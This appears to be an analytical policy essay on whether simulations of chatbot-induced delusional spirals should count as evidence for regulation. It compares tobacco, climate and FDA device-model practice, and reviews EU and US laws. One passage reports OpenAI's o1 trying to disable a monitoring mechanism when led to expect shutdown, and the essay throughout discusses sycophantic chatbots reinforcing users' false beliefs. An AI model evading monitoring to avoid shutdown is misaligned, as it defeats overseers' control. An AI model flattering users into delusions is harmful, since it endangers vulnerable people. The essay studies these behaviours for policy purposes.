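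Tobacco is also a poor example of acting before confirmation. As Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount, good studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and one from 1954 found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link to lung cancer in 1964. A year later, the doctor in the quiz was asking Congress to wait. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". An industry can prolong doubt about a harm long after researchers have confirmed it.

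Fossil fuels are a closer parallel, because much of the early evidence came from models, and governments would have been right to act on those models. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's own researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues put at 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

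Climate modellers, like the chemists who warned about ozone, could start from laboratory measurements, but people modelling chatbot users have no such measurements. Independent academics also reached similar results.

The histories of tobacco and oil are more useful as warnings about who holds the evidence. Companies in both industries knew things about their products that the public didn't. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania also came from data that outsiders can't check. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues are careful not to attribute the motives of tobacco companies to AI developers, many of which have published safety plans. Independent checks would be worthwhile even if every developer were honest, because honest researchers also make mistakes.

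### Simulation as evidence in California

After his veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to help California work out its approach. The resulting report, published in June 2025, counts historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm, which is a broader view than the veto message might suggest. It doesn't argue for or against any particular bill.

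The first reason it gives is that people can sometimes predict a harm reliably without seeing it. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. The second is that some risks build up from many individual decisions, so simulating use at scale may catch risks that testing one AI model at a time can miss. The third is that early choices are hard to reverse. Engineers designed the internet for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of all connected computers within a day, and the underlying weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial.

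Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, in which the British government used economic models to estimate the cost of climate change. The review put the long-term loss at no less than 5% of economic output a year, and the cost of reducing emissions at about 1%. If reducing emissions prevented the whole loss, it would be worth the cost as long as the models had more than a one-in-five chance of being right.

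The nuclear example that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues give supports simulating people less than it seems to. Physicists could predict the damage because they had tested the theory behind the weapon, and no theory of how people form beliefs is that reliable. The AI tests they cite don't involve simulated people either. In one, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs after researchers led it to expect a shutdown. Bommasani and colleagues say that probably none of these cases shows an immediate risk, and they offer no scale for deciding how much weight a simulation deserves.

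In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) comes closer to a standard by counting simulations and theory as rigorous evidence if their methods are transparent, replicable and sound. Chandra and colleagues' model meets the first two conditions because anyone can rerun it. Whether it is sound depends on its purpose, since it can show that a harm is possible but not how often it happens.

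Other fields have procedures for judging evidence. Bommasani points out that public-health officials use a system to grade evidence, and that the UN's climate panel expresses its uncertainty in standard phrases tied to numerical ranges. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, to help build scientific consensus on AI policy in a similar way. A similar panel for AI could say that a simulated harm is possible but its frequency is unknown, which would be harder to misread than "researchers prove chatbots cause delusions".

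### Why wait for demonstrated harm?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of policy based on speculative risks. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they dismiss estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at nearly any mental task) because no past data exists to calibrate them. They also reject the precautionary principle as a guide to AI policy.

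In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a risk: counting similar past events, deriving the probability from a well-tested theory, and asking experts for their judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroid impacts, but neither works for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason to trust experts' guesses about an event with no precedent. A government that restricted people's freedom based on such a guess could not justify the restriction to those who don't share the guess.

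One proposal is to build resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For delusional spirals, a government could train doctors to ask patients about chatbots, fund crisis services, and make sure developers can withdraw a faulty model quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Much of this would help people with delusions whatever the cause, so it would be worth doing even if a simulation of these spirals turned out to be wrong. Resilience does less for irreversible harms such as suicide.

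Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to risk estimates is a good reason to ignore the spiral model's percentages, but a weaker reason to ignore the spiral itself. Researchers could collect the missing data, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour gathering such evidence.

The investor Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of earlier technology. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also recommend focusing on marginal risk. It is fair to ask how much chatbots add to the risk of delusions. Some of the people who became delusional while using a chatbot might have done so on an internet forum or with an admiring friend, and nobody knows how many. But finding out requires records of ordinary users as well as harmed ones, and developers hold those. A company that demands proof of marginal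 risk while opposing disclosure is asking its critics for evidence they cannot get.

Another strong argument for requiring demonstrated harm first is that legislators need some way to choose among possible harms. Researchers can simulate new harms much faster than anyone can check them, and evidence of real harm is much harder to produce. If a simulation were enough to justify a law, whoever built the most models would strongly influence what governments restrict.

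Existing law also provides some protection in the meantime. Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths without waiting for chatbot legislation, much as prosecutors convicted the creator of the Morris worm under a general computer fraud law. But courts act only after somebody has been hurt, and they decide one case at a time.

People who say there isn't enough evidence are sometimes wrong. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI, but according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, the international experts put bias among the risks with clear and established evidence of harm. Asking for evidence is only useful if the person asking will say what would be enough.

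The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticise the article because its proposals are vague and five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to industry. But they also accept delaying substantive rules when evidence is lacking. The two sides mainly disagree about whether gathering evidence should wait too.

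### How device reviewers judge a simulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for deciding how far to trust the computer models that medical device manufacturers use to predict, for instance, whether a metal implant will crack under repeated strain. The FDA issued guidance on such models in November 2023, and an FDA scientist explains the guidance's nine steps in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), the transcript of a public briefing.

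The manufacturer first states a question about the world, which must be narrower than "is the device safe?". Second, it describes how it will use the model to help answer that question and what other evidence it will use. Third, it assesses "model risk", the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. In the remaining steps, it plans, collects and judges evidence on whether the model is good enough for that use.

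Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (Aycock, Battisti and colleagues, 2024) defines model influence as the model's contribution relative to the other evidence, which ranges from low when the decision rests mainly on other evidence to high when the model is the only evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm would follow from a wrong decision, whether or not anyone used a model to reach it. The more influential the model and the worse the consequences, the more rigorous the checks have to be.

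The supporting evidence can be of eight kinds, including checks of the code, measurements used to set the model's numbers, comparisons with results from laboratory tests, animals or patients, and scientific reasons for thinking the model plausible. No particular combination is required. One FDA adviser admitted at the briefing that the justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes".

Reviewers can accept a model when testing on people is impractical. For example, a metal implant may heat up inside an MRI scanner, and measuring the damage in patients would be very difficult. Manufacturers can instead compare the model with an implant heated in a laboratory. A reviewer at the briefing said that a company could in theory win approval for a device in the highest risk class using models alone, but that it would be "quite challenging" in practice.

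### The spiral model under the device rules

The guidance covers models built from physics, known mechanisms or other first principles, and excludes purely statistical models and machine learning. Nobody has to apply it to chatbots, but researchers have begun to use its approach in other fields, as in *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology*, and Chandra and colleagues' model at least represents a mechanism. The table applies the guidance's steps to two possible decisions about flattering chatbots.

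| Step | A duty to monitor | A ban |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should developers have to measure how often users grow more certain of delusions? | Does flattery delude enough people to justify removing every chatbot that flatters? |
| What the model contributes | Ideas about what to measure, such as confidence over many turns and true facts left out | The claim that flattery can cause spirals in people who reason well |
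| Model influence | Low, because case reports already justify looking | Medium to high, because the case reports don't establish a cause |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Wasted effort and lost privacy, or harm that nobody records | Millions lose a product they value, or preventable deaths continue |
| Proof the model needs | Correct code and a plausible mechanism | Measured inputs, and predictions that match real users |

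The model is good enough to support the monitoring duty. Konigsberg's reconstruction supports the code, and the experiments on people make the mechanism plausible. A regulator could defend the duty without mentioning the model, so an error in the model would do little to weaken the case for the duty.

Almost all the important evidence for the ban is missing. Nobody has measured the model's main inputs or shown that it predicts who will spiral or how many will. A ban would also remove far more than the worst products, since Kirgis and colleagues found in their audit that even GPT-5 was often sycophantic.

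Researchers could collect some of this evidence without deluding anyone. As with the heated implant, an experiment on mild beliefs would test the mechanism at a safe level.

The medical scale for probability would need changing, because it is designed for one patient's risk and can make a harm to a very large population look small. In Aycock and colleagues' example, a harm that affects between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients counts as "remote". OpenAI's figure for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.07%, falls in that range but represents hundreds of thousands of people.

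A more basic difference is who bears the burden of proof. A device manufacturer uses a simulation to show that its product is safe, and usually can't sell a high-risk device until the FDA agrees. Chatbots don't need such approval, and the simulations in dispute come from people who think the product is dangerous. Demanding strict proof only from critics would therefore protect the product rather than its users.

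The same test should apply to developers. If a company says its chatbot is safe because simulated users didn't become deluded, its claim relies heavily on the simulation, and the consequences of an error are severe. By the FDA's reasoning, the company should have to show that its simulated users respond as vulnerable people do. No developer or researcher has shown this yet.

### What the law requires

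The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to consider harms that haven't happened. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include both actual and "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and society. A code of practice published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It lists simulations among the acceptable evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of people.

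Simulation therefore has an official role in Europe, though mainly in looking for risks. A published model of delusional spiralling makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but the developer might still assess the risk and conclude that it is small. It is also unclear whether ordinary flattery counts as manipulation, because the code refers to the "strategic distortion" of beliefs, and a chatbot may flatter only because its training rewarded agreement. The AI Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm raises a similar difficulty.

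California adopted SB 53, a law on frontier AI, three months after Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published their report. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as "foreseeable and material". The harm has to come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, so ten thousand people who became deluded in separate conversations wouldn't qualify.

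Laws on companion chatbots are more relevant. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both cover chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must tell users, in the circumstances each law specifies, that they are talking to a machine. California also requires operators to remind children to take breaks and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This reporting requirement is the kind of process regulation Casper and colleagues want, although it doesn't require operators to count delusions.

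### Which evidence persuaded lawmakers?

The public case for SB 243 relied mainly on deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother campaigned for the bill. In August 2025, a few weeks before the legislature passed the bill, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Chandra and colleagues' model can't have influenced either state's law, because it didn't appear until February 2026.

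The cases affected both whether the laws passed and what they cover. Legislators who had heard about suicidal teenagers wrote rules about suicide and children. Neither law limits flattery, and neither would have helped Eugene Torres much, an adult whose problem was a growing false belief. Torres also knew he was talking to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that knowing this didn't protect people from flattery, so the required notices may do little to prevent spirals. Legislators who had also seen the simulation might have asked about sycophancy and about adults.

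California nearly adopted a rule that did address sycophancy. AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors.

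His worry was reasonable, because a simulation could make that standard almost impossible to meet. To show that a chatbot is capable of a harm, a critic needs only one realistic conversation in which it happens, however rare such conversations are. Under a rule against reasonably likely harms, the critic would at least have to address how often they occur.

Regulators who only want information need much less evidence. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, using a power that doesn't require it to suspect a violation. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited deaths and other reported cases, and asked for independent audits and pre-release safety tests. Those tests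 will have to use simulated users, because companies can't ethically try to delude real people.
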